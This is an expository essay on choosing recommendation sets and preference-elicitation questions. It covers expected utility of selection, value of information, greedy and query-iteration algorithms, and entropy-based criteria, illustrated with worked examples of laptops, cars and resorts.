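Suppose a dealer adds a purple three-wheeler that scores 0.5 on economy and 0 on power, and a yellow pickup that scores 0 on economy and 0.5 on power. They differ in colour, shape and both measured features. An economy-minded buyer gets 0.40 from the three-wheeler and a power-minded buyer gets 0.40 from the pickup, so the pair is worth 0.40, less than the saloon alone.

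Two cars may look identical in a photograph and differ only in their gearbox, one manual and one automatic. If half of all buyers want each type, and a buyer's utility is 0.8 with the right gearbox and 0.2 with the wrong one, either car alone has an expected utility of 0.5. Offering both raises this to 0.8, because each buyer can choose the right one.

Variety adds nothing when the system already knows what the person wants. Adding the sports car to the hatchback helps only power-minded buyers, who gain 0.78 − 0.34 = 0.44, so the set's value rises by 0.44 times the probability that the buyer is power-minded. That increase is 0.18 under the original belief, 0.004 if the probability is 1%, and zero if the probability is zero. Uncertainty about the person isn't enough to justify variety, either. If the buyer's weight on economy might be 0.7 or 0.9, the hatchback is the favourite in both cases,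 and a second car adds no value.

Systems that measure diversity by features make errors in all these situations. *Maximal marginal relevance*, a technique from 1998, scores each candidate by its relevance to the request minus a penalty for its similarity to the options already chosen. *Entropy Guided Diversification and Preference Elicitation in Agentic Recommendation Systems* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that uses this method as one of its two ways to rank products, with a weight of 0.85 on relevance. The penalty helps remove near-copies, which are rarely useful. But it would also lower the second gearbox's score, and it doesn't change as the system learns about the person.

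The assistant's other ranking method comes closer to covering the belief. It favours sets whose products together have all the features the user likes, and penalises products with features the user dislikes. Judging features across the whole set is a weakness if the user will buy only one product. If one laptop has a long battery life and another has a fast processor, the set has both features, but someone who needs both in one machine may be better off with a compromise that is best at neither.

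Coverage depends on who likes what, so how the options' utilities vary together matters as much as their averages. Suppose a safe option is always worth 0.5, while a risky one is worth 0.9 to half of the buyers and nothing to the rest, for an average of 0.45. If each buyer picks the better of two options, a pair of safe options is worth 0.5. A pair of risky options is worth an average of 0.45 if the same buyers like both, 0.675 if liking one is independent of liking the other, and 0.9 if each appeals to exactly the buyers who dislike the other. In *Data-Driven Solution Portfolios*, Lattanzi, Maggiori and colleagues (2024) study the same objective for planning problems, in which a planner prepares k solutions before knowing the conditions and later uses the best one. They conclude that the solutions must be "diverse and anti-correlated".

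The same mathematics applies if the probabilities describe a crowd instead of one unknown person. If a shop can stock only two laptops, and half its customers are editors and half are travellers, it should stock A and D. In *Budgeted Social Choice*, Lu and Boutilier consider groups that must share a limited number of options. They find that good solutions typically contain diverse options, each tailored to a different type of person, and argue that ordinary methods of combining people's rankings into one are unsuitable for this task.

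### Diminishing returns

Under noiseless choice, adding an option never lowers the value of a set, since people can ignore it. A new option adds less value when the set already contains more.

Take one possible person w, and let m be the utility of their favourite option in S. If the system adds a new option a, this person gains u(a; w) − m if they prefer a to their old favourite, and nothing otherwise:

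gain = max(0, u(a; w) − m)

Take a larger set Q that contains everything in S. The person's favourite in Q is at least as good as their favourite in S, so m is at least as high and the gain from adding a is no larger. This holds for every w, and the gain in EUS is the average of these gains weighted by the belief, so it is also no larger for Q than for S. A set function with this property is called *submodular*.

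In the laptop example, B is worth 0.55 on its own. It adds 0.05 to a set that contains only C, because editors slightly prefer B to C, but it adds nothing to a set that also contains A, because editors much prefer A to B.

The proof doesn't depend on the form of the utility function or belief, but it does require the person to pick their favourite. Viappiani and Boutilier show that diminishing returns also hold under constant noise, although a new option can then lower the value of the set. Under the logistic model, diminishing returns can fail. For example, an economy-minded buyer who sees only the hatchback gets a utility of 0.76. If γ = 5, adding a sports car lowers the expected utility of their choice by 0.052, and adding a second identical sports car lowers it by another 0.039. Diminishing returns would require the second loss to be at least as large as the first.

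### Choosing the options one at a time

Finding the best set can take a very long search. A pool of 187 options contains 17,391 pairs and about 1.8 billion sets of five. Viappiani and Boutilier note that the problem is NP-complete as the set size grows, so no known method is fast in every case. They had pointed out ten years earlier, in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (2010), that diminishing returns make a simple shortcut reasonable.

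The shortcut is a *greedy algorithm*:

1. Start with the option that has the highest expected utility.
2. Calculate how much each remaining option would add to the EUS of the current set.
3. Add the option with the largest gain, and repeat from step 2 until the set has k options.

On the four laptops, B and C tie for first place. Suppose the algorithm picks B. Adding A would gain 0.2, adding C 0.05 and adding D 0.25, so the algorithm adds D and finishes with a pair worth 0.8. This beats the 0.6 of top-k but misses the best pair, because B is a compromise laptop and the algorithm cannot remove it. The next section describes a procedure that can replace options. If there is room for a third laptop, the algorithm adds A and reaches 1.0, although nobody will then want B.

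How bad can the greedy set be? Suppose the best set of k options is worth V and the greedy set so far is worth v. Adding all k of the best set's options to the current set would bring its value to at least V, so together they would gain at least V − v. By diminishing returns, the gains from adding each of them separately sum to at least as much. At least one of them must therefore gain (V − v)/k or more, and the greedy algorithm picks an option at least that good. Each step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. Starting from zero, the final set is worth at least

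1 − ((k − 1)/k)^k

of the best possible value. This is 75% for pairs, 70% for sets of three and 68% for sets of four. It falls towards 1 − 1/e, about 63%, as k grows. The greedy pair of laptops reached 80%.

These percentages are less informative than they look because they depend on an arbitrary zero point. Choices reveal only differences in utility, and the guarantee requires only that no utility is negative. Adding 1 to every laptop's utility would raise the greedy pair's score from 80% to 90% of the best without changing anything for the customer. Measured as improvement over showing one laptop, the greedy pair gains 0.25 out of a possible 0.45, or 56%. In Viappiani and Boutilier's simulation with rental flats and error-free choices, the plotted values all lay between about 4.4 and 5.3, so even sets chosen at random beat a guarantee of 63% or 75%. The guarantee rules out very poor sets,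 but experiments are needed to show how close greedy sets usually come to the best.

Diminishing returns also reduce the amount of calculation needed. An option's gain can never increase as the set grows, so its last calculated gain is an upper limit on its current one. After choosing B and D, the algorithm finds that A would still add 0.2. It doesn't need to recalculate the gain from C, which would have added only 0.05 in the previous round.

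Some pools are too large even for this. In the problems that Lattanzi and colleagues study, each option is a combination of many elements, so a program can't list them all to find the one with the largest gain. They give a different algorithm that runs in a reasonable time and still comes within a constant factor of the best set.

The guarantee also no longer applies if adding an option can reduce the value of the set. *Entropy Guided Diversification and Preference Elicitation in Agentic Recommendation Systems* cites a guarantee of 1 − 1/e for its method of covering liked features. The standard theorem supports this for the coverage part of the score, but not automatically for the whole score, because the penalty for disliked features can make the total fall when a product is added.

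### Why longer lists can be worse

If people never made mistakes, and we ignored the effort of reading, it would be best to show as many options as possible. When people can make mistakes, each extra option is another one they might pick wrongly. The table shows what happens when the laptop shop adds the two compromise models to the ideal pair.

| Laptops shown | EUS, noiseless | EUS, constant noise, β = 0.1 | EUS, logistic, γ = 5 |
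|---|---|---|---|
| A, D | 1.000 | 0.905 | 0.992 |
| A, B, D | 1.000 | 0.860 | 0.950 |
| A, B, C, D | 1.000 | 0.815 | 0.916 |

When the set includes A and D, B and C are nobody's favourite, so adding them can only lead people to choose the wrong laptop. Under the logistic model, they do more harm than a very poor laptop would, because people are more likely to choose a decent alternative by mistake.

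Viappiani and Boutilier calculate how much logistic mistakes can cost. For two options separated by a gap z, the expected loss is the gap multiplied by the probability of picking the worse one:

loss = z / (1 + exp(γz))

The average loss is largest when the gap is moderate, because mistakes are frequent but minor when the gap is tiny, and serious but rare when it is large. With γ = 3, the average loss is 0.005 for a gap of 0.01, 0.089 for a gap of 0.33 and 0.047 for a gap of 1. The loss peaks at a gap of 1.28/γ, where people choose wrongly about 22% of the time and lose 0.28/γ on average.

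For k options, the largest possible loss is L/γ, where L satisfies L exp(L) = (k − 1)/e. It occurs when one option is best and all the others tie. It is 0.46/γ for three options and 1.10/γ for ten. People barely notice a difference of 1/γ, so even the largest loss with ten options is small.

Because of the same limit, a designer can run the greedy algorithm as if choices were noiseless and still have a guarantee under the logistic model. The guaranteed percentage falls by the largest possible loss divided by the noiseless value of the best set. For pairs of laptops with γ = 5, it falls from 75% to about 69%. The greedy pair, B and D, achieves 77% of the best pair's value.

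Lengthening a list helps until the growing risk of a mistaken choice outweighs the shrinking benefit of another option. Viappiani and Boutilier looked for this point in a simulation based on a university's database of 187 rental properties, with ten features such as price, size and distance from campus. After each simulated student answered five preference questions, the system built sets of various sizes. When the students made mistakes according to a logistic model, the expected utility of selection (EUS) of the greedy set peaked at eight options, then slowly declined. Sets built by other methods stopped improving at around 10 to 12. Pairs chosen at random had lower average value than the single best recommendation, because the students sometimes picked an unappealing flat.

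A list of eight is not a general recommendation, since the results are averages over 30 runs on one database and more careful students would have benefited from a longer list. The article gives γ as 0.33 in the text but 1.5 in the graph's caption, so it is unclear how noisy the choices were.

A system allowed to show *up to* k options can also avoid the decline after the peak by stopping earlier. Under constant noise, if no single option would improve the current set, diminishing returns imply that no group of additional options would either. A smaller or entirely different set might still be better, so the guarantee for noiseless choice doesn't carry over. Viappiani and Boutilier suggest a randomised version of the greedy algorithm, which on average achieves at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the best value.

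A longer list may still be worthwhile if the system will use people's answers to improve a later recommendation. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for people whom an algorithm has turned down, for example for a loan. The system shows them several plans for reversing the decision, such as changing jobs or getting a degree, and they choose the one that would be easiest. It selects the plans greedily by expected utility of selection (EUS), calculated as if people answer without error, even when its model of their answers allows for mistakes.

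De Toni and colleagues tested the system on simulated users with sets of two and four plans. Sets of four generally led to better final plans than sets of two, whether or not the users made mistakes in their answers. The final plan was scored on a scale where 0 means it is as good as a plan made with full knowledge of the user's preferences, and 1 means it is no better than a plan for the average user. After ten questions on one dataset, the score was about 0.09 with four plans and perfect answers, and about 0.40 with two plans and mistakes simulated by a logistic model. The simulated users compared four plans as carefully as two, which a real person who has just been refused a loan might not do.

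## Why the best set to recommend is also the best question

EUS measures the value people get from a set if they keep the option they pick. A shopping site that will make another recommendation can also use their choice to find something better.

The *expected posterior utility* (EPU) of a query set S is the expected utility of the best single recommendation once the system knows the answer:

EPU(S) = Σ P(x | S) EU*(x picked from S), summing over every x in S

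EU*(x picked from S) is the highest expected utility of any option in the candidate pool, after the system updates its belief on the choice of x. Subtracting what the system could achieve without asking gives the *expected value of information* (EVOI):

EVOI(S) = EPU(S) − EU*

Here EU* is the expected utility of the best recommendation under the current belief. It is the same for every question, so the set with the highest EPU also has the highest EVOI. An answer that could never change the recommendation has an EVOI of zero, however much it reveals about the person. (Information gain, which the next section covers, does count such answers.)

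EUS can be much lower than EPU. In the laptop shop with only video editors and travelling executives, the two compromise laptops B and C have an EUS of only 0.6. But once the customer chooses between them, the shop knows which type of customer it has and can recommend A to an editor or D to a traveller, with a utility of 1 in either case. So the EPU of B and C is 1.0, and their EVOI is 1.0 − 0.55 = 0.45.

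A poor set of recommendations can therefore be an excellent question. But Viappiani and Boutilier proved that, for a single question, a designer doesn't have to choose between pleasing the customer and learning about them. If people pick without mistakes, the set of k options with the highest EUS also has the highest EPU of any set of k, and its EUS and EPU are equal. In the laptop shop, that set is A and D, which scores 1.0 on both.

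### The proof

EPU is never below EUS. After the person picks x, the system can always recommend x itself, which gives exactly the EUS. It will recommend something else only if that has a higher expected utility.

The second step replaces the options in a set. For each option xᵢ in S, let xᵢ′ be the best recommendation in the whole pool after the person picks xᵢ. Call the set of these replacements T(S). The claim is that T(S) is at least as good as a recommendation as S was as a question:

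EUS(T(S)) ≥ EPU(S)

To see why, take one possible person w. If the system asks S and then makes its recommendation, this person ends up with xᵢ′ whenever they pick xᵢ, so their average utility is

Σ P(xᵢ | S, w) u(xᵢ′; w)

If the system shows them all the replacements instead, they take the one they like best and get max u(xᵢ′; w). This is at least as large as any weighted average of the replacements' utilities. The inequality holds for every person, so it also holds on average over the belief. Letting people choose from the final recommendations is therefore at least as good as asking a question and then choosing for them.

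Now let S* be the set of k options with the highest EUS, and let S be any other set of k. Then

EPU(S) ≤ EUS(T(S)) ≤ EUS(S*) ≤ EPU(S*)

The first inequality comes from the replacement step, the second holds because no set has a higher EUS than S*, and the third was shown in the first step of the proof. So no question has a higher EPU than S*. When S is S*, both ends of the chain are EPU(S*), so all the terms are equal and EUS(S*) = EPU(S*).

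Two different answers can lead to the same recommendation, so T(S) may have fewer than k options. If the answers contain no mistakes, this does no harm, because the system can fill the empty places with any options without lowering EUS.

The proof does not depend on the form of the utility function or the shape of the belief, and the options can be laptops, flats or robot policies.

### Five options and ten questions

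Viappiani and Boutilier's five-option example, which appeared briefly in the previous section, shows how the replacement works. The options have these features:

x₁ = (0.35, 0.68), x₂ = (0.9, 0.2), x₃ = (0, 0.75), x₄ = (1, 0), x₅ = (0.5, 0.3)

A person's utility is w times the first feature plus (1 − w) times the second, and w is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best single recommendation is x₂, with an expected utility of 0.55.

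| Pair shown | EUS | EPU | Best recommendations after the two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ | 0.662 | 0.672 | x₁, x₄ |
| x₁, x₃ | 0.521 | 0.622 | x₂, x₃ |
| x₁, x₄ | 0.674 | 0.674 | x₁, x₄ |
| x₁, x₅ | 0.536 | 0.646 | x₁, x₄ |
| x₂, x₃ | 0.654 | 0.662 | x₁, x₄ |
| x₂, x₄ | 0.567 | 0.658 | x₁, x₄ |
| x₂, x₅ | 0.560 | 0.631 | x₂, x₃ |
| x₃, x₄ | 0.661 | 0.669 | x₁, x₄ |
| x₃, x₅ | 0.507 | 0.673 | x₁, x₄ |
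| x₄, x₅ | 0.556 | 0.662 | x₁, x₄ |

The pair x₁ and x₄ ranks first on both measures. People with w below 0.51 pick x₁. Their average w is 0.26, and at that weight x₁ is the best option in the pool, with a utility of 0.596. Everyone else picks x₄. Their average w is 0.76, and at that weight x₄ is the best option, with a utility of 0.756. Weighting these utilities by the probability of each answer gives 0.674. The EUS and EPU are equal because the option each group picks is also the one the system would recommend to that group.

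In general, the best set to recommend is also the best set to ask about. If the system can ask only one question before its final recommendation, it should ask the person to choose from the set with the highest expected utility of selection (EUS), then recommend whatever they pick.

However, a set with low EUS can still be a good question. The pair x₃ and x₅ has the lowest EUS in the table but the second-highest EPU. Few people would be happy with either option, but the answer shows whether w is above or below 0.47, which is almost as useful as knowing whether it is above or below 0.51. So EUS is a poor way to rank questions in general. The theorem guarantees only that no set is a better question than the one with the highest EUS.

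The proof also shows that, if users answer without mistakes, a system never needs to ask about products that don't exist. The replacements all come from the real pool, so for any question that includes hypothetical products, some set of real ones is at least as good. Viappiani and Boutilier consider this important in practice because behavioural scientists often criticise questions about hypothetical items.

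A parallel result holds without any probabilities. The system keeps a list of every utility function that fits the answers so far, and judges a recommendation by its *maximum regret*, the most that a person with any of these functions could lose by taking it instead of their favourite. It judges a set the same way, assuming that people take the option they like best, and it judges a question by the maximum regret that would remain after the least helpful answer. The same replacement argument shows that the best set to recommend is also a best question. In the five-option example, the best single recommendation has a maximum regret of 0.5, while the pair x₁ and x₄ has a maximum regret of 0.07, both as a set and as a question. In simulations with rental flats and sets of three, a method that adds options one at a time was recommending the best flat after about 25 questions and could prove it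 was the best after about 35. Choosing the three options with the lowest individual regret took about 50 questions to reach a proof. This version's main weakness is that it has no natural way to allow for mistakes.

### What mistakes do to the result

Under constant noise, the theorem still holds with a small change. Suppose people pick their favourite with probability α and each other option with a smaller probability β. Asking S then leads to the replacement for the person's favourite with probability α, and to each other replacement with probability β. If the system shows the replacements directly, the one the person likes best has the larger probability, α. That can't lower the average, so the second step of the proof still holds.

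The theorem now compares sets of *at most* k options, because if T(S) is smaller than S, filling the empty places can now lower its EUS. As Viappiani and Boutilier noted in 2011, the original wording would still hold if the system could show the same option twice. With β = 0.1, the pair x₁ and x₄ is still the best on both measures, at 0.641.

Logistic noise does more damage. People choosing from the replacements may now make a mistake that the system would have avoided by choosing for them. Write Δ for the limit that the previous section gave on the cost of such mistakes, about 0.279/γ for a pair. Adding it to the chain gives

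EPU(S) ≤ EUS without noise(T(S)) ≤ EUS(T(S)) + Δ ≤ EUS(S*) + Δ ≤ EPU(S*) + Δ

so the best set of recommendations is at most Δ worse than the best question. The table shows three of the ten pairs, with EUS before the stroke and EPU after it.

| Pair | No mistakes | Logistic, γ = 10 | Logistic, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ | 0.662 / 0.672 | 0.647 / 0.653 | 0.555 / 0.555 |
| x₁, x₄ | 0.674 / 0.674 | 0.662 / 0.662 | 0.544 / 0.560 |
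| x₃, x₄ | 0.661 / 0.669 | 0.651 / 0.662 | 0.502 / 0.570 |

At γ = 10, the pair x₁ and x₄ is still the best to recommend, and as a question it ties with x₃ and x₄ to three decimal places. At γ = 1, the best pair to recommend is x₁ and x₂, but the best question is x₃ and x₄.

The utilities of x₁ and x₂ never differ by more than 0.55, while those of x₃ and x₄ can differ by as much as 1, so people choose more reliably between x₃ and x₄. But x₃ and x₄ are risky to offer to someone who often picks the wrong one. The system does better to ask people to choose between these two extremes, then recommend x₁ to those who picked x₃ and x₂ to those who picked x₄.

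Viappiani and Boutilier point out that for pairs, the limit Δ equals a difference in utility so small that people would misjudge which option is better 43% of the time. For sets of ten, it equals a difference that they would misjudge about 25% of the time. Actual losses in their data were well below the limit. Across all pairs of rental flats with γ = 10, the average loss from mistakes under the logistic model was 0.009, compared with a limit of 0.028.

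However, the value of a question can be small too. In the five-option example with γ = 1, the limit is 0.279, but even a perfectly answered question has an EVOI of only 0.124, so the guarantee is not useful. The actual shortfall is only 0.015, but the best question has an EVOI of 0.020 and the best pair of recommendations has an EVOI of 0.005, so a system that relied on the equivalence would get a quarter of the available benefit. With γ = 10, the guarantee is useful because the limit is 0.028, well below the best EVOI of 0.112.

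Logistic noise also weakens the case against asking about imaginary products. Suppose people with γ = 1 compare (100, 0) with (0, 100). Almost everyone has a huge preference one way or the other, so the model predicts almost no mistakes, and the EPU is about 0.67, compared with 0.570 for the best real pair. I doubt real people would answer absurd questions so reliably, but the calculation shows how much the conclusion depends on the response model.

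### Query iteration

The replacement step in the proof also works as an algorithm. Viappiani and Boutilier call it *query iteration*:

1. Start with any set of k options.
2. For each option in the set, update the belief as if the person had picked it, and find the best recommendation in the pool.
3. Replace the set with these recommendations.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the EUS stops rising.

Under noiseless choice or constant noise, no round can lower the EUS or the EPU. Under logistic noise, a round can make the set worse, but by at most Δ.

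On the four laptops, the greedy algorithm finished with B and D, worth 0.8. Query iteration can improve this pair. Only an editor would pick B, and the best laptop for an editor is A, so A replaces B. Only a traveller would pick D, which is already the best laptop for a traveller, so D stays. One round therefore gives A and D, the best pair. In the five-option example, starting from x₁ and x₃ takes two rounds, first to x₂ and x₃ and then to x₁ and x₄. The EUS rises from 0.521 to 0.654 to 0.674.

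The algorithm can get stuck. If the set contains only the best single recommendation, there is only one possible answer, the belief doesn't change and the replacement is the same option. The "question" then has no value at all. Larger sets can also be stable without being the best. For these reasons, query iteration guarantees only 1/k of the best possible EUS, or 50% for pairs, compared with 75% for the greedy algorithm. (Both figures assume that no utility is negative.)

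A good starting set avoids the worst of this. One method begins with the best single recommendation, then draws a possible person at random from the belief and adds that person's favourite if they strictly prefer it to everything already in the set. If people choose without mistakes, this starting set is always worth more than the single recommendation, so the algorithm can't fall back to that recommendation. Another method starts from the greedy set, so its result is never worse than that set.

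### How long the search takes

A program that looks for the best question directly has to go through every possible set, update the belief for every possible answer, and search the whole pool for the best recommendation after each update. The theorem lets the program look for the set with the highest EUS instead, which doesn't require searching the pool after each update. This reduces the worst-case running time by a factor equal to the size of the pool.

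In 2011, Viappiani and Boutilier reported these times for two datasets:

| Method | 187 options | 506 options |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search by EPU | 1,815 seconds | 2 weeks |
| Exact search by EUS | 405 seconds | 2 days |
| Greedy | 1.02 seconds | 0.93 seconds |
| Query iteration | 0.15 seconds | 0.05 seconds |

Switching from EPU to EUS reduced computation by a factor of about four in one case and seven in the other, much less than the size of the pool. Most of the improvement came from giving up exact search. The theorem contributed by showing that greedy selection by EUS would also produce good questions.

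The 2020 article reports faster times. With 506 options, an exact search for the best pair took 41 seconds, the greedy algorithm 0.06 seconds and query iteration 0.01 seconds. Exact search still quickly became impractical, taking 98 seconds for sets of three from only 187 flats. With the greedy algorithm or query iteration, a shopper would notice the delay from sampling far more than the time needed to choose a pair. Viappiani and Boutilier represented the belief with 50,000 random samples and had to draw new ones every four to eight questions, which took 30 to 60 seconds.

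Both fast methods still look at every option in the pool, which becomes a problem when there are millions. In *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020) avoid most of this work by initially treating any combination of features as a possible product. The program starts with a few imaginary products and repeatedly adjusts their features in the direction that raises the EVOI fastest. It then replaces them with real products in a single step at the end. The fastest version uses the equivalence theorem directly by treating the options in the question and the recommendations after the answer as the same set.

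With a million books and 500 samples of possible readers, the fastest gradient method took about one second to choose a set of five, while the greedy algorithm took nearly 18. With 1,682 films, the greedy algorithm was faster, taking 0.04 seconds compared with 0.95. On a set of 200,000 books, the gradient methods' first questions were weaker, with an EVOI of about 0.076 compared with 0.089 for other methods. Starting the search from the favourites of randomly drawn readers made the results competitive, but Vendrov and colleagues measured the running times with the starting method that had produced the weaker questions.

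### Simulated conversations

A high EVOI matters only if it leads to good recommendations after a reasonable number of questions. Viappiani and Boutilier tested this on simulated users with randomly drawn weights. After each answer, they measured the loss, which is the utility the user would give up by taking the system's best recommendation instead of their true favourite.

When the questions compared pairs of rental flats and the answers contained no mistakes, the greedy algorithm did almost as well as exact search and found the best flat in roughly 10 to 15 questions. Query iteration was somewhat slower. With sets of three, showing the three flats with the highest expected utility worked poorly in the early rounds but gradually caught up with query iteration.

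They then let users make mistakes, following a logistic model. With sets of three flats and γ = 20, the greedy algorithm found the best flat in about five questions and query iteration in about eight. With γ = 5, the greedy algorithm needed about 12 questions and query iteration about 10. The greedy algorithm chose its questions as if users never made mistakes, but Viappiani and Boutilier mention that allowing for mistakes when choosing questions brought no advantage in other tests.

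The greedy algorithm had more trouble with pairs from the Boston housing data, which has 506 entries. With γ = 5, it usually found the best option, but in a few runs it settled on an inferior one, so the average loss never reached zero. Query iteration, which has the weaker guarantee, did well in the same test. Viappiani and Boutilier concluded that the greedy algorithm's theoretical guarantee may not be enough in practice. These averages come from only 20 simulated users, so a few bad runs have a large effect.

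Vendrov and colleagues found similar speeds with 5,000 artificial items. The average loss was 10.45 before any question. The greedy algorithm and query iteration both reduced it to 1.0 in seven comparisons, and one of the gradient methods did so in five.

### When the system cannot show what it can recommend

The proof assumes that the question and the final recommendation draw on the same pool of items. It still works if the system can also ask about items it can't recommend, because the replacement step removes them. But it can fail if the system can recommend items it can't show in a question.

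Suppose that, in the five-option example, the system can recommend any option but has photographs of only x₁, x₃ and x₅. Of the three pairs it can show, {x₁, x₅} has the highest EUS, 0.536. The best question is {x₃, x₅}, which has an EPU of 0.673 but the lowest EUS of the three. Choosing the pair with the highest EUS would give an EPU of 0.646 and lose more than a fifth of the available EVOI.

This situation is common, because comparing complete products can be tedious. Vendrov and colleagues also study questions about partly described items, such as whether someone prefers a truck or a coupé, or a comedy or a drama. Nobody can buy a coupé with no other features, so these options can't be recommended, and the program has to work with EVOI directly. Biyik, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation*, consider asking whether someone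 wants a more or less thought-provoking film than the ones on the screen. The answer is a direction, which the system can't recommend. They also describe a mixed format, in which people first pick a film and then say how it should differ.

Some systems never recommend the items they ask about. Boutilier, Zemel and Marlin (2003), in *Active Collaborative Filtering*, describe a film service that asks people to rate one film and then recommends a different one. The equivalence theorem doesn't apply here, but expected value of information (EVOI) is still useful for choosing the question. In their tests on real ratings, asking for the rating with the highest EVOI improved recommendations significantly more than asking about a random film. Asking about the films on which other users disagreed most was virtually no better than random.

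### When the belief is wrong

The equality between EUS and EPU holds for any belief, even a false one, because the system calculates both numbers from that belief. But if the belief is false, neither number reliably predicts the utility people actually get.

For example, the laptop shop believes that every customer is either an editor or a traveller, so it shows A and D and expects a value of 1.0. If its customers care equally about speed and battery life, A and D are each worth only 0.525 to them. They would have been better off with B and C, worth 0.55 each, which top-k would have shown. The customer's choice then makes things worse, because the shop takes picking A as proof that the customer is an editor.

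The simulations don't test what happens when the system's initial belief about users is wrong, because Viappiani and Boutilier gave it the same distribution that had generated the users. The results therefore show how well the methods work under favourable conditions. A shop with only a rough guess about its customers should expect to ask more questions.

### Looking only one question ahead

The subtitle of Viappiani and Boutilier's 2011 article, "There Is No Exploration/Exploitation Tradeoff!", is true of the next question but not of a whole conversation. EVOI is *myopic*, meaning that it measures the value of each question as if no others would follow. A myopic system would therefore never discover the kind of pair that Boutilier, Zemel and Marlin warn about, in which neither question affects the recommendation when asked alone but the two change it dramatically when asked together.

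*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives an abstract example that could describe a travel agent. Six resorts lie around a lake. The customer would love two neighbouring resorts, worth about 0.95 each, and dislike the other four, worth about 0.05 each. Each of the six neighbouring pairs is equally likely to be the favourite. The agent sells six tours, one for each pair, which end at either resort in the pair with equal probability. The agent also sells a city break worth about 0.75 to everyone. The right tour is worth 0.95, but a tour chosen at random is worth only 0.35 on average, so the agent's best recommendation is the city break.

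The agent can ask whether the customer would love a particular resort. If the answer is yes, two pairs of resorts remain possible. The best tour is then equally likely to be worth 0.95 or 0.5, which averages 0.725, less than the city break's 0.75. If the answer is no, four pairs remain and the best tour is worth 0.5. The agent recommends the city break either way, so every such question has an EVOI of zero and a myopic agent asks nothing. Yet two or three of these questions are always enough to identify the right tour and raise the customer's utility from 0.75 to 0.95.

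Choice queries avoid this particular trap if people make no mistakes. If some possible customer would prefer another option to the current best recommendation, showing both has a higher EUS than showing the best one alone, so the query has a positive EVOI. For example, the agent could ask the customer to compare the city break with one of the tours. One customer in six would prefer the tour and gain 0.2, so the EPU is 0.783.

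But an agent that asks the best question at each step can still learn slowly. Comparing the city break with one tour after another is the best choice at every step by both EUS and EVOI. After three comparisons, the agent has found the right tour half the time, and the expected utility is 0.85. A better plan starts by comparing two tours on opposite sides of the lake. This question has an EVOI of zero, because the answer leaves three possible pairs and the best tour is then worth 0.65. But two more comparisons always find the right tour, so the expected utility after three questions is 0.95.

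The original problem returns when answers are noisy. In the five-option example with γ = 1, five of the ten pairs have an EVOI of zero because one unreliable answer isn't enough to change the recommendation, although several might be.

Boutilier's solution is to plan the whole conversation as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a standard model for making a series of decisions without knowing the true state of the world. The unknown state is the person's utility function. At each point, the system either asks a question, which has a cost, or makes its final recommendation. Leaving out discounting, the value V of a belief is the larger of two numbers:

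- the expected utility of the best recommendation now
- the highest value, over all possible questions, of Σ P(r) V(belief after answer r) minus the cost of the question

The second number contains V again, so it includes the value of every later question the answer might make worthwhile. In the travel example, this gives the first question about a resort a positive value, provided that the penalty for asking questions is small enough.

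V is hard to calculate because it has to cover every belief the system could hold. Boutilier approximated it with a simple formula and adjusted the formula over many thousands of rounds. For a problem with four outcomes and six possible decisions, the main stage took about 3.3 hours on a 2002 computer. With 20 outcomes and 30 decisions, each adjustment took almost eight times as long. This all happens before the conversation starts, and choosing a question then takes a few hundredths of a second. But because the approximation was rough, the system frequently got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions, and it sometimes kept asking after it had enough information to make the best decision. Computers were much faster by 2020, but Viappiani and Boutilier still considered the approach impractical for anything but trivial problems.

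The results of Vendrov and colleagues suggest that the loss from choosing questions myopically can be modest in practice, but also that there is little point in finding the myopically best question exactly. On film ratings, they measured how many comparisons several methods needed to reduce the average loss by about 90%. An exhaustive search for the pair with the highest EVOI took more than a day to run and needed six comparisons. The first two reduced the loss quickly, but progress then slowed. Drawing two possible viewers at random from the belief and asking about their favourite films needed five.

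## Choosing questions by how much they reveal

Under EVOI, a question has value only if its answer could change the next recommendation. Many researchers, especially in robotics, instead score a question by how much its answer would reveal about the person's utility function, even if the system can't use that knowledge right away.

### Entropy and four criteria

The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*. If a quantity has possible values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy in bits is

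H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, and a certain outcome has none. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has only 0.47 bits, because a guess of heads is usually right. In the car example, where the buyer is economy-minded with probability 0.6, the system's uncertainty about the buyer is 0.97 bits.

Four criteria for choosing a query set S are common. *Uncertainty about the answer* is the entropy of the answer itself:

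H(r | S) = −Σ P(r | S) log₂ P(r | S)

P(r | S) is the probability of answer r, averaged over the belief. A system using this criterion asks the question whose answer it is least able to predict.

*Disagreement* measures how far several possible utility functions w₁, …, w_M differ in their predictions. They may be random draws from the belief or separately trained neural networks. For a comparison, disagreement is the variance of the predicted probability that the person picks x:

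D(S) = (1/M) Σ [P(x | S, wₘ) − average prediction]²

*Volume removal* comes from Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, who used it to teach a simulated car how to drive. Imagine the belief as a solid with a volume of 1, which is taller over the likelier weights. When the person gives answer r, the system multiplies the belief by P(r | S, w), as Bayes' rule requires. Before it rescales the result, the solid has shrunk to a volume of P(r | S), so the answer has removed 1 − P(r | S). The average over the possible answers is

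V(S) = Σ P(r | S) [1 − P(r | S)] = 1 − Σ P(r | S)²

*Information gain* is the expected fall in the entropy of the belief:

I(S) = H(w) − Σ P(r | S) H(w | r)

Information gain can also be written in terms of the answer:

I(S) = H(r | S) − Σ P(w) H(r | S, w)

The first term is the uncertainty in the system's prediction of the person's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the person's preferences were known exactly, because people make mistakes and are sometimes nearly indifferent between the options. Subtracting the second from the first leaves only the uncertainty that comes from not knowing those preferences.

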